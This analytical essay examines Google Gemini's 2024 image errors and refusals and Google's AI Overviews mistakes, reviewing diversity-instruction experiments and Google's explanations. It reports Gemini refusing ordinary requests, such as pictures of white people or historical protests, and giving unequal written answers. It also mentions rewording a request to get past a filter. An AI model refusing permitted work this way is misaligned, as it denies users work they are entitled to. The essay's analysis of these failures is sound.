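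The extracted text would be stronger evidence if many users, working separately, had got the same sentences word for word, since a model rarely invents exactly the same text twice. Gostev's report has the advantage that he made it before the scandal, when there was no famous failure to explain. I still put more weight on the Fairchild reply, the ImageFX pictures and OpenAI's precedent.

### What rewriting cannot explain

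Prompt rewriting can't fully explain Gemini's refusals to draw white men, though Platformer reported that they "came as a result of the bot re-writing user prompts". Adding variety to a request for a white couple should have changed the couple in the image, not caused a refusal. Rewriting might have caused refusals indirectly, if a later check rejected the added words, but then requests for Black couples should have failed about as often.

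Some evidence suggests that Gemini used a separate filter. According to the Times, Gemini at first refused to draw a German soldier from 1943, then did so after the user trivially changed the wording. Such a change can get a request past a filter that checks for particular words, but a language model would have processed both versions equally well. Robertson could not get the soldiers on a desktop computer, but the colleague got them in the mobile app. Google may have run different checks on the two, or the difference may have been chance. Brussels Signal reported that "strong white man" produced an error message, while "strong black man" produced a selection of pictures.

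Most of the refusals to show white people read differently from an error message. In Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*, Gemini gave one user a short reply about its guidelines, but gave reporters a longer explanation of how a picture of a white person "reinforces harmful stereotypes". When asked to celebrate white people's achievements, it said it was "hesitant" because the media had historically favoured white people. A word filter doesn't compose arguments like these, so the chat model almost certainly wrote them, though it may only have been supplying a reason for a decision a filter had already made.

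Gemini's written answers make it more likely that the chat model was also making the decisions about images. When Fox Business asked for the achievements of white people, half the people Gemini listed were not white, including Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi. It answered the same question about Black, Hispanic and Asian people accurately and without a disclaimer. These answers involved no image model or image filter. Google had either trained the chat model in a way that made it treat the groups differently or given it standing instructions that had the same effect.

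Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected dozens of such replies in *The Gemini Incident Continues*, argued that Google had trained Gemini to classify a large group of requests as harmful. Either such training or a broadly written instruction could explain why so many different wordings set off refusals. The refusals also went beyond race. Associated Press reporters, in an article carried by WSVN, found that Gemini would not generate images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. The pause may explain some of these refusals, since the reporters ran their tests a day after it, but one refusal cited the "trivialization of sensitive topics" instead of giving the stock message about the pause.

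### Guardrails, haste or ideology

Albergotti blames faulty guardrails on top of sound models. That explains the pictures well, given the images ImageFX produced, but it explains the refusals less well unless "guardrails" includes behavior that Google trained into the chat model itself.

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" but that the problem could be solved with a lot of work. He thought the team probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. OpenAI's experience supports his view that the problem was solvable, since it refined its own instructions over time and mostly avoided Google's kind of error. But he was guessing about resources, and Solana's sources suggested otherwise. One estimated that the team spent half its engineering hours on diversity, and people close to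 the project said the team knew about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they were right, Google had done plenty of work, but much of it was misdirected.

Other critics blamed Google's values. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees said the company's culture put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of excellence. Such a culture could explain why nobody stopped the launch, but the fault could still have been in any layer of the system.

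President Donald Trump made a more specific claim in his executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He wrote that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". He did not name Google, though the examples are Gemini's, and he gave no evidence about training. Taken literally, the claim is doubtful for the image model and possible for the rewriting model, if Solana's account is correct.

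Trump said "another AI model" had refused to celebrate white people's achievements in pictures. Gemini had refused to do this, but in the Fox Business test Microsoft's Copilot also failed to produce such pictures, and ChatGPT drew planets, books and a DNA helix with no people. Trump may have meant Copilot or ChatGPT, or he may have attributed one of Gemini's two faults to a different model.

The order's requirements do not quite address the problem it describes. It restricts which large language models federal agencies may buy, and leaves to later guidance whether the same principles should apply to other kinds of model, such as image generators. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid requiring model weights where practicable. Good evaluations might reveal a preference trained into the weights,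 which is what the order alleges, but a system prompt would reveal only written instructions, such as one about diversity.

### How often it happened

Nobody outside Google knows how common these failures were, as the Post noted at the time. People post failures because they are funny or infuriating, and they rarely post ordinary pictures. X would have looked much the same whether Gemini got half its pictures of people wrong or one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, ten million pictures would have given users ten thousand bad ones to share.

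A screenshot also leaves out earlier attempts and sometimes the earlier conversation. The Associated Press could not independently verify which requests produced the best-known pictures. Mowshowitz found that Gemini would sometimes refuse a request and sometimes grant it for no clear reason. He also found that Google quickly patched examples that had drawn millions of views, so failing to reproduce one a few days later proved little. He argued that if a widely shared refusal had been a fluke, someone would presumably have pointed it out. That is a fair reason to believe the refusals were not flukes, but it doesn't show how often Gemini refused.

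Getting one would have required a fixed list of requests, several attempts at each, and a count of every result, including the unremarkable ones. After the pause on 22 February, outsiders could no longer do this with the original system.

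## Experiments that add diversity instructions to image prompts

The screenshots from February 2024 suggest that something rewrote users' requests, but isolating the effect of a diversity instruction requires a controlled experiment. Researchers send an image model the same request with and without the instruction. The model's weights are identical in both cases, so a consistent difference between the two sets of pictures must come from the added words.

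Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, added diversity instructions to image prompts about hundreds of historical events. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, an older model whose weights anyone can download. They could not include Gemini because Google had switched off its ability to generate pictures of people.

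### From a historical event to a score

Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs an event since 1700 with a role that people played in it, and lists the racial groups or genders that took part. The researchers describe the cases as fact-checked, but OpenAI's language model GPT-4o did most of the checking. It proposed the events and roles, then labelled the groups after reading passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Two student volunteers reviewed 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

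For each case, the image model receives a request for "faces of the representative people" in that role at that event. FairFace, a face-classification program, then assigns each face in the picture one of seven races and one of two genders. The researchers compare the results with the groups in the record. They then repeat the process with a diversity instruction, using two wordings adapted from earlier studies. One asks for people "from diverse racial groups". The other adds the condition that anyone can hold the role "irrespective of their skin color or races".

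Two of the benchmark's four scores are most relevant to Gemini. Involved-demographic accuracy is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly shows or leaves out, based on which groups took part. Factual diversity divergence is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by the number of possible groups.

Suppose only white people held a certain role, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes the white group and correctly leaves out four others, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It shows two groups too many, so its divergence is 2/7, or 29%.

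A picture that showed only Black people in the same role would also have an accuracy of 5/7, because it wrongly includes one group and wrongly omits another. Its divergence would be zero even though the picture is completely wrong, because it shows the right number of groups. Divergence can also be negative, so pictures with too few groups offset those with too many when the scores are averaged.

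### What the instructions changed

Both wordings made DALL-E 3's pictures more varied and less accurate. For race, the first wording lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 56.6% and raised divergence from 19.0% to 28.4%. The second lowered accuracy to 56.4% and raised divergence to 31.0%. One of Wan and colleagues' examples shows Founding Fathers with the wrong racial mix, the same error that had embarrassed Google.

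Most of the inaccuracy was present even without diversity instructions. Images generated without them had errors in an average of about two and a half of seven racial categories, compared with about three for images generated with them. Images generated without the instructions also showed a net excess of 1.3 racial groups, which the instructions raised to at least two.

Without any diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 was less accurate on race than a model that drew only white faces would have been. The benchmark's counts imply that such a model would have scored about 72% across the 600 race cases, because most groups are absent from most events and leaving them out earns credit. The all-white model's divergence would have been about −18%, and DALL-E 3's was about as large but positive.

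The face classifier probably accounts for part of this. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared FairFace with human labels on 100 generated images and found that it got gender wrong about 2% of the time and race about 20% of the time. If those errors were independent from face to face, the classifier would have about a two-in-three chance of labelling at least one person in a picture of five white people as another race. A later benchmark, *BiasIG* (2026), leaves out classifiers of this type because they confuse the main subject with people in the background. These errors affect pictures made with and without an instruction in much the same way, so the drop in accuracy between the two is more reliable than either score.

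DALL-E 3 may also have been following a diversity instruction when the researchers gave none, because OpenAI had tuned its rewriting of requests to ask for more diverse people. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that the rewritten requests often added "diverse" or terms such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic". *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) reproduces an alleged leak of the rewriting instructions, which require a stated descent and gender for each person. If something similar was active during the DoFaiR tests, the researchers were comparing one diversity instruction with two, and the effect of a first instruction would be larger than the one they measured. Rewriting can't be the main reason for the poor starting point, though, because Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran themselves without a rewriting step,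 started at 63.7%.

Image models also seem to depict history poorly. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three newer open models to generate 30,000 pictures of people doing ordinary things in different periods, without diversity instructions. White people were generally over-represented, but other groups were sharply over-represented in pictures of farming and religion. One of the models, FLUX.1, drew too many men cooking in past centuries and too many women in seventeenth-century education. The historical baseline was GPT-4o's estimate, which the researchers call a coarse approximation. Some errors were clear without a baseline, such as headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s.

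Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy than DALL-E 3 when given the same instructions, falling to 60.8% with one wording and 58.6% with the other. DALL-E 3 probably follows instructions more closely. If that is the reason, a careless instruction reduces accuracy more in models that follow instructions better, and improvements in image models would not by themselves have prevented Google's problem.

DALL-E 3's pictures became more diverse in 54.7% of the race cases. In nearly two thirds of those, or about 35% of all race cases, they also became less accurate. In the remaining race cases, the instruction either added no diversity or added it without reducing accuracy. The latter can happen when several groups took part and the original picture left some of them out.

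### The 181.66% increase

The paper's main result is that diversity instructions increased divergence from the historical record by 181.66% on average. This figure is the average of four relative changes, all for DALL-E 3, so it does not necessarily mean that the pictures became nearly three times as wrong.

| Test and wording | Divergence without instruction | Divergence with instruction | Relative change | Change in percentage points |
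|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, "diverse groups" | 19.0% | 28.4% | +49.8% | +9.5 |
| Race, "irrespective of" | 19.0% | 31.0% | +63.4% | +12.0 |
| Gender, "diverse groups" | 5.22% | 21.3% | +308.6% | +16.1 |
| Gender, "irrespective of" | 5.22% | 21.1% | +304.8% | +15.9 |

The gender results dominate the average because they start from a low baseline. A 16-point increase is large relative to 5.22% but would be modest relative to 50%. The gender cases also count for half of the average, though they make up only a fifth of the benchmark. For race, which caused most of the trouble at Google, the average increase is about 57%.

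One of the gender results is also doubtful. DALL-E 3's four scores for the "diverse groups" wording match Stable Diffusion's scores on the same test to two decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same four scores by chance, so someone most likely copied a row into the wrong place. Without this result, the average falls to about 139%. The remaining gender result is very similar, so the possible mistake does not overturn the finding that the instructions added women or men where the record had none.

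Wan and colleagues also report an 11.03% fall in accuracy. That figure is relative too, but it is more representative because the individual falls range from 8.5% to 13.1%.

### Giving the image model the facts

The proposed remedy, which Wan and colleagues call fact-augmented intervention, keeps the diversity instruction and adds historical information to it. Before the image model runs, a language model answers a question about the racial or gender make-up of the people in the role, then turns its answer into an instruction for the image model. The language model relies on what it learned in training in one version and first reads passages retrieved from Wikipedia in the other. For comparison, the researchers also had a language model think step by step about the request without pointing it toward the historical facts.

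The race results for DALL-E 3 are below, with the "diverse groups" wording before the slash and the "irrespective of" wording after it. Without a diversity instruction, accuracy was 64.9% and divergence was 19.0%.

| Added to the diversity instruction | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% / 56.4% | 28.4% / 31.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% / 62.9% | 21.1% / 23.5% |
| Facts the language model recalls | 66.1% / 60.9% | 22.0% / 26.3% |
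| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% / 69.5% | 15.0% / 14.4% |

Retrieved facts more than restored the accuracy lost on race. Recalled facts did so with only one of the two wordings, and with the other they did worse than plain reasoning. On gender, both kinds of facts brought accuracy back to about its original level, while plain reasoning barely helped. Wan and colleagues explain that a language model can correctly work out that only men took part in an event but still follow the diversity instruction and plan how to change that.

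Part of retrieval's success comes from the design of the test. The remedy searches Wikipedia with the same kind of queries the researchers used to make the answer key, so the language model receives much of the same material that determined the right answers. Historians' labels would have been a harder and fairer test. Even with this help, accuracy stayed below the 72% that the hypothetical model would score by drawing only white people.

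The experiment also can't show that the remedy keeps diversity where users would want it, because all of the cases are historical and the scoring counts any departure from the record as an error. A product like Gemini has to vary the people in pictures of a firefighter but depict the Founding Fathers accurately, and DoFaiR tests only the second task. Adding retrieval to an image tool would also add another place where faults could occur.

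### Whether the trade-off persists

Huang and colleagues proved that a trade-off between accuracy and diversity is unavoidable in one sense. Take a question with *k* possible answers, of which one is correct, and suppose a model gives the correct answer with frequency *a*. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its answers, from 0 when they are all the same to 1 when every option is equally common. The highest entropy the model can reach is

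$$g_k(a) = -\frac{1-a}{\log k}\,\log\frac{1-a}{k-1} \;-\; \frac{a\log a}{\log k}.$$

With four options and 70% correct answers, the model's entropy can be at most 0.68, which it reaches by spreading its wrong answers evenly over the other three options. With perfect accuracy, its entropy must be 0 because it always gives the same answer.

This holds only for answers to the same kind of question. A company can generate varied images of firefighters and still depict popes accurately if its system can tell the two requests apart. In practice, the system may not make that distinction reliably.

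*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine image models on its own benchmark, DivBench, which has 20 subjects that should vary, such as a farmer or a chief executive, and 40 that should not, such as a pope or a samurai. Precision falls when a model shows groups that don't belong, and recall falls when it leaves out groups that do. Most of the models had high precision and poor recall, so their usual fault was too little variety. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the best recall, but it was more likely to add variety where it didn't belong.

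The researchers then tried several ways of adding diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering pictures at random toward different genders and races lowered precision, because it treated popes and chief executives alike. In another method, a language model decided which attributes each subject leaves open, by majority vote over several attempts, and then wrote suitable attributes into the prompt. This method had the best precision and recall of all those tested. On this evidence, fitting the instructions to the subject largely removes the trade-off. However, the benchmark has only 60 subjects, and another AI model judged the pictures.

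A smaller experiment, Peinl's *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), came closer to Gemini's reported design. It used four language models to rewrite requests to reduce bias, then sent the results to three open image models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of people at work, the share of non-white people roughly doubled, from 25% to about 55%, with three of the four rewriters. Five of the 41 requests imitated ones that went viral during the Gemini affair, and the language models mostly handled these correctly. But Mistral's model turned three of four kings of England into women, and ChatGPT's rewrite specified a female pope, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew as a Black pope. Five historical requests are too few to give an error rate, but they do show that a capable language model can usually recognise such cases without a carefully tuned instruction.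 Even so, occasional failures would produce many embarrassing pictures in a product with millions of users.

Fixed instructions can also fail to increase diversity in newer image models that use a language model to interpret the request. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the people in such pictures departed from an even mix, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even. A fixed fairness instruction made the mix slightly less even, raising one model's score from 0.859 to 0.880 and another's from 0.857 to 0.872. Writing a new instruction for each request lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746. The study did not test historical accuracy.

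Several newer methods try to avoid overriding the user. *EquiSteer* (2026) skips its adjustment when a request already specifies an attribute. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) is closer to fact-augmented intervention, because a language model looks up demographic proportions, with sources, before it writes the image requests. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) tests a rewriting method on recent commercial systems, including GPT-5-image and Gemini 3 Pro. The method must keep any attribute that the user states, such as "female" in "a female nurse". This safeguard would not cover "a pope", which specifies no attribute, and OpenAI's 2022 rule had the same gap.

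*KG-FairDiff* reports more balanced pictures overall, with some setbacks on Gemini 3 Pro that it attributes to safety filters and conflicting cultural cues. All 100 of its test requests are about occupations. None of these experiments tests the historical accuracy of a 2026 commercial system given a diversity instruction. The newer systems may well handle the old Gemini requests correctly, but the published results don't measure how often they do.

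### What the experiments imply about Gemini

Written instructions are enough to produce errors like Gemini's. Wan and colleagues got DALL-E 3 to depict a racially mixed group of Founding Fathers by adding a few words to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. This makes it more plausible that the text users extracted from Gemini explains its errors.

These experiments don't show that diversity instructions caused Gemini's errors, since other methods can produce similar pictures. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025, *FairImagen*) made Stable Diffusion 3 draw a more even mix of people without adding words to the prompt. They altered the model's numerical representation of the prompt, removing much of the information that separates one group from another. The trained rewriting model that Mike Solana's sources described could also have produced Gemini's errors.

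The size of the effect doesn't transfer to Gemini either, because none of these experiments used Imagen 2. Friedrich and colleagues wrongly name Imagen 3 as the model behind Gemini's pictures in February 2024, but their test is still informative because Imagen 3 showed too little variety. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) found the same tendency in Imagen 4 Fast, which over-represented white people by 20% in pictures of occupations, compared with US census data. Google's later image models thus err in the opposite direction from the Gemini app of February 2024. If Imagen 2 was similar to them, the variety in Gemini's pictures must have come from something Google added, which would support Raghavan's account of the tuning.

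This evidence largely doesn't cover the refusals, because the experiments score the people in finished pictures and do not count requests that a system declines. In Peinl's study, however, language models given long, detailed requests to make less biased began to flag problems that had little to do with bias. They removed the gun from a soldier whom the user had asked to see armed, and flagged a copyrighted superhero. This suggests that a broad instruction to avoid bias can also make a language model more cautious in general, so Gemini's wrong pictures and its refusals, though different faults, could have had a common source.

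## Google's explanation of the AI Overviews errors

Elizabeth Reid's post of 30 May 2024 was more specific than anything Google's executives had published about the Gemini pictures. She gave causes, explained one error in detail, listed fixes and gave a statistic. Her central claim was that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other products built on language models might, because the feature shows only information that top web results back up. She attributed most errors to Google misinterpreting the query, misinterpreting "a nuance of language on the web", or having little good information to draw on.

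Of the causes Google gave, only the shortage of good information is a problem with the web. Misinterpreting a question or a page is a failure of comprehension in Google's own system.

### Misread questions and misread pages

When a query is misread, the error may come from Google's ranking systems instead of the language model, since they also interpret queries. Reid noted that other Search features have the same trouble. Misread pages are stronger evidence of a problem with the model, which summarizes the text of web pages. If a summary reverses what a page means, the fault most likely lies in the model's weights or its instructions.

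According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, and the overview answered that there had been one, Barack Hussein Obama. The overview drew on a chapter in an academic book whose title was a question about whether Obama was America's first Muslim president. Mitchell said the system had taken the chapter to mean the exact opposite of what it argued. Neither a strange query nor a poor web page can explain the error, because the question was clear and the source was serious. Retrieval may have contributed if it gave the model only the title or a short extract, but even the title did not state that Obama was Muslim.

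Whether this counts as hallucination depends on the definition. Reid used the word narrowly, for making things up. Google had used it more broadly in October 2023 in *An overview of SGE*, its guide to Search Generative Experience, the opt-in experiment that became AI Overviews. Venkatachary (2023) wrote there that the feature, "like all LLM-based experiences", might hallucinate, that is, it might "misrepresent facts or inaccurately identify insights". The Obama answer fits that description. The guide listed separately a fault Google had already seen in testing, in which the system found a suitable page but misinterpreted its language enough to change the meaning. Google therefore knew about misread pages at least seven months before it opened the feature to everyone in the United States.

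Sundar Pichai was also more candid about hallucination than Reid. In the week of the launch, before the rocks and glue answers became famous, he said on The Verge's podcast Decoder that hallucination was "still an unsolved problem" and in some ways "an inherent feature" of language models, because it is also what makes them creative. He said such models were not necessarily the best way to get at facts, so Google was grounding them in Search, though they would still sometimes get things wrong. Reid did not contradict this, because she qualified her claim with "generally". But Pichai described hallucination as a weakness of the models that Search partly corrected, while Reid wrote as though Search had corrected it and the remaining errors had other causes.

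### Data voids

Reid's third cause was data voids. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing coined the term and developed it with the researcher danah boyd. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. A search for "basketball" returns an almost endless supply of pages, while a random string of letters returns none. Between these extremes are many rare queries that return only a few pages each, often bad ones.

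"Data Voids" gives Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, as an example of a harmless void. Most of the top results for it were pages that weather and property services generate automatically for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the name, so anyone with an agenda could have written a page about the town and easily got it onto the first page of results. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

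Golebiewski and boyd worried mainly about manipulation. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people who wanted to blame the left linked the town's name with "Antifa" before much reliable reporting existed. Other data voids form around racist search terms that only extremists use. Still others passively reflect social bias, as when an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men. The rocks question most resembles the Harrold-Oklaunion example, because nobody had planted the joke to mislead people who searched for dietary advice about rocks.

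Golebiewski and boyd also argued that search companies cannot fix a data void by removing bad pages, because new ones will replace them until someone publishes something better. Google can, however, decline to write an overview, an option that didn't arise with the lists of links they studied. It has more reason to withhold an overview than a list, because a list lets users see how thin the results are. An overview is worded just as confidently when it draws on one poor page as when it draws on fifty good ones. Shah (2024), in *Are We Ok With “Overviews” For Our Information Needs?*, similarly complained that users no longer get the context and variety of results that might help them spot a bad answer.

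Google already had a rule for data voids before the launch. Venkatachary's guide explained that the experiment "aims to not generate an AI-powered snapshot" for them. Reid called the rocks question a data void, but she did not mention the rule or explain why it had failed.

### How many rocks should I eat?

Google's rule for when to show an AI Overview was the first chance to stop this answer. Reid wrote that practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that few web pages considered it seriously. Google had said it would not show an AI Overview under those conditions.

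The question also falsely assumes that people should eat rocks. Google had already worked on the problem of false premises in featured snippets, the boxes above the search results that quote a passage from one web page. In one case, a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln returned a snippet with the date of the real assassination. In August 2022 Google announced that it had trained its systems to detect false premises better, which reduced the number of snippets on such queries by 40%. It also began warning users when it had little confidence in the results as a whole. Either method could have kept the rocks answer off the page. Perhaps Google had not applied them to AI Overviews, or the page it found seemed too reputable to trigger them.

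That page belonged to ResFrac, which Reid described as a geological software provider. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduced the opening of the Onion article and linked to the rest, because the geophysicist in the accompanying photograph was an adviser to the company. Blocking a list of satirical sites during retrieval would have removed The Onion but not ResFrac's page. Judging the page by its publisher would also have failed, since a geology company is a sensible source of information about rocks, so the retrieval system had to detect the joke from the text itself.

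Checking the answer against its source would not have helped either. Google had trained the experiment's models to find web pages that corroborated their output, and ResFrac's page does corroborate the advice to eat one small rock a day. Reid correctly wrote that the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that addressed the question. An overview can have perfect claim fidelity, meaning that the page it cites supports every claim, and still repeat nonsense from that page.

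This only partly excuses the error. The extract on ResFrac's site also recommended hiding loose rocks in ice cream and reported that Americans had gone to hospital after trying to eat boulders. A model able to summarise that passage could very probably have answered, without any web page, that people should not eat rocks. If so, it followed its source instead of using information it already had. Google wanted the model to follow sources so that it would not invent things, and this protection against hallucination may have made the error more likely.

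The error also changed which pages Google could find for the rocks query. ResFrac added a note welcoming its "AI visitors" and mentioned that the BBC, The Atlantic and The New York Times had reported on the advice. Within days, there was plenty of serious journalism on the subject. Golebiewski and boyd had described the same effect after the 2015 church murders in Charleston, when news coverage gave search engines better pages to show for a racist phrase the killer had searched for. Anyone who repeated the rocks query in June 2024 and got a sensible answer could not tell whether Google's engineers or the new coverage had fixed it.

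### Glue on pizza

The glue answer needs a different explanation, because the user had asked an ordinary cooking question. Cheese sliding off pizza is a common problem, and good advice on it is easy to find. Futurism's *In Deep Dish* found some in the Reddit thread that the overview had drawn on, where the top comment was "Too much sauce, bro". The question did not fall into a data void, and no reasonable trigger rule for nonsensical queries would have blocked it.

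Retrieval was the first stage that could have prevented the answer. The thread was relevant, but the comment about glue was a joke by a user called Fucksmith. It had eight upvotes, according to 80 Level's *People Are Baffled by Google's AI Unhinged Pizza Advice*. A system that weighted readers' votes would have ranked the comment about the sauce higher. Chirag Shah, a University of Washington professor who studies search, told MIT Technology Review that the post probably looked relevant to the query but that something went wrong in retrieval. He added that the model that writes the answer "doesn't question" what it receives.

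Others blamed Google's training data. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* connected the answer with Google's annual payment for Reddit's data and described the AI as "poisoned" by what people post. In GBH's *Google's new AI Overview feature shows the tech's weaknesses, BU expert says* (2024), Brian Kulis of Boston University argued that a system will learn what unreliable sources such as Reddit posts say, and that the problem will be hard to fix without removing that kind of data from training. If so, the fault lay in the model weights, which Reid did not mention.

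The evidence suggests that the overview copied the Reddit comment from a retrieved page rather than recalling it from training data. The overview repeated the comment's measurement, an eighth of a cup, and its odd word "tackiness". The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* concluded from the match that the answer was not a complete hallucination. A model could memorise such a comment during training, but it is much less likely to memorise one obscure joke than to copy from a page it has retrieved. Even if Google had removed every Reddit post from its training data, the overview could still have given the same answer as long as retrieval supplied the thread.

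The model that wrote the overview could also have left out the glue. Instead, it introduced the glue with "You can also add", apparently after at least one other suggestion and in the same tone. Shah argued in his essay that people use common sense between finding a page and acting on it, and that Google's system did not. He also cited an overview that answered a normal question about a broken car indicator by recommending new "blinker fluid", which does not exist. Shah was not a neutral observer, since he and the linguist Emily Bender had argued against this use of language models since 2021. Still, the glue and blinker-fluid answers show that jokes could get into answers to sensible questions, which Reid's emphasis on odd queries tends to obscure.

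Reid treated the glue answer as a problem with forums, which she said were often a great source of first-hand information but sometimes led to "less-than-helpful advice". She separately said that overviews had misinterpreted the language on web pages in "a small number of cases". But taking a joke literally also misinterprets language. If missed jokes count, those cases include both of the answers that made the feature notorious, and misinterpretation played a much larger part in the errors than Reid suggested.

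### The screenshots Google called fake

Reid wrote that some of the screenshots were fake, and that overviews giving dangerous results about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Google was in a good position to know, because it could check its own records, and screenshots of a search page are easy to forge. But Google also had an interest in casting doubt on the worst examples, and it published nothing that would let outsiders confirm the denial.

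Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, advised people who saw screenshots of odd AI Overviews to run the searches themselves. Seeing the same answer could confirm that a screenshot was real, but its absence didn't prove the screenshot was fake. By 30 May, Google had already changed its systems and removed some overviews, so a genuine answer from the previous week might no longer appear.

### The repairs, layer by layer

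Reid wrote that Google had made "more than a dozen technical improvements" and listed some of them. The table groups these by the layer they most plausibly affect, with an assessment of whether each could have prevented the three errors above.

| Announced measure | Likely layer | Rocks | Glue | Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of nonsensical queries | Trigger rule | Yes | No | No |
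| Limits on satire and humour | Retrieval | Yes, if Google detects satire on ordinary sites | Perhaps | No |
| Limits on user-generated content where it could give misleading advice | Retrieval | No | Yes | No |
| Restrictions on queries where overviews were not proving as helpful | Trigger rule | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Further refinements for health queries | Trigger rule | Perhaps, if eating rocks counts as health | No | No |
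| Removal of overviews that break content policies | Output filter | Only after someone notices | Only after someone notices | Only if the policies cover it |

Half of these measures determine when an overview appears. Pichai had explained the reasoning for such rules on the Decoder podcast, when the host showed him that a search for "best Chromebook" had not automatically produced an overview. He said Google had held it back because the ordinary results might be better to show first. Tightening these rules is a sensible way to handle queries like the one about eating rocks, but it doesn't change the model.

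The limits on satire are harder to classify as a change to retrieval or to comprehension. Google could have excluded known humour sites, which would be a simple change to retrieval. But to catch ResFrac's copy, it would need software that recognises satire from the words alone, which is a comprehension problem even if a separate model handles it. Google limited user-generated content, such as posts on forums and social platforms, only in answers that "could offer misleading advice", so its systems still had to identify those answers.

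Reid was vaguest about how Google fixed misread pages, the kind of error behind the Obama answer, although this error most clearly involved the model. She wrote only that Google had responded with "improvements to our algorithms" or by removing answers under its policies. Those algorithms could belong to almost any layer of the system.

Reid did not announce any retraining of the model or new instructions for it, but she disclosed only some of the changes. The undisclosed changes, which made up at least half, could have included both, and Google may have chosen to describe the fixes that were easiest to explain to the public.

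Outside researchers did suggest changes to the model. Suzan Verberne, a natural language processing researcher at Leiden University, told MIT Technology Review that developers could train a model to recognise when a question has no answer, and instruct it to assess the quality of a retrieved page before using it. "Proper instruction helps a lot!" she said. She also proposed flagging risky queries so that the system refuses to answer them, which is close to what Google announced. Another researcher, in a response published by Mozilla, hoped for systems that could trace each sentence to the search result behind it. This would not have stopped the advice about glue, but seeing Fucksmith's name beside it would have warned readers.

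Reid wrote that Google does not "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but looks for updates that help with many queries at once. A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that Google was also continuing to remove overviews on certain queries that broke its policies. In June, Reid told staff that Google would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. She said the company would test extensively, take thoughtful risks and respond quickly when something went wrong.

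### One in 7 million

The only error statistic in Reid's post is that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because Reid defined a violation as information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's policies. A false claim, such as that Obama was Muslim, may not break any of those rules.

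If overviews had appeared on 70 million different queries, Google's figure would mean that it had found violations on fewer than ten of them. The figure would be the same if another 7 million answers had given wrong dates or prices or named the wrong president, because it doesn't count such errors.

The figure is based on unique queries, so a query counts once whether one person or a million people type it. A harmful answer to a popular question could therefore reach a large audience and add only one violation to the count. The figure also covers only the violations that Google found. Reid said the company was monitoring feedback and outside reports, but she did not explain how it had searched for other violations or whether it had counted the rocks and glue answers.

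Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* reported in its summary that one in every 7 million unique queries had resulted in a violation. The summary left out the condition that an overview had appeared, which makes the rate sound as though it applied to all of Search.

### Accuracy "on par" with featured snippets

Reid's only claim about accuracy was that AI Overviews were "on par" with featured snippets in Google's tests. She gave no percentage for either feature and did not define an error or describe the queries, so readers could not check the claim. A much later outside analysis by the AI start-up Oumi for The New York Times found overviews accurate about 90% of the time, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

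Google's comparison of AI Overviews with featured snippets also offers limited reassurance. Snippets made mistakes too, including one that gave a date for Snoopy shooting Abraham Lincoln. A snippet quotes one page, so readers can see the source of the words, while an overview may combine several pages in Google's own wording. Even if the two features are wrong equally often, readers may find an overview's errors harder to notice.

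Venkatachary's guide reported that human evaluators were more likely to trust fluent, conversational answers and less likely to catch their errors. Google said it had restrained the style of its generated answers for that reason. Still, if Google's accuracy tests relied on human judgment, AI Overviews could have scored somewhat better against snippets than they deserved because they were more fluent.

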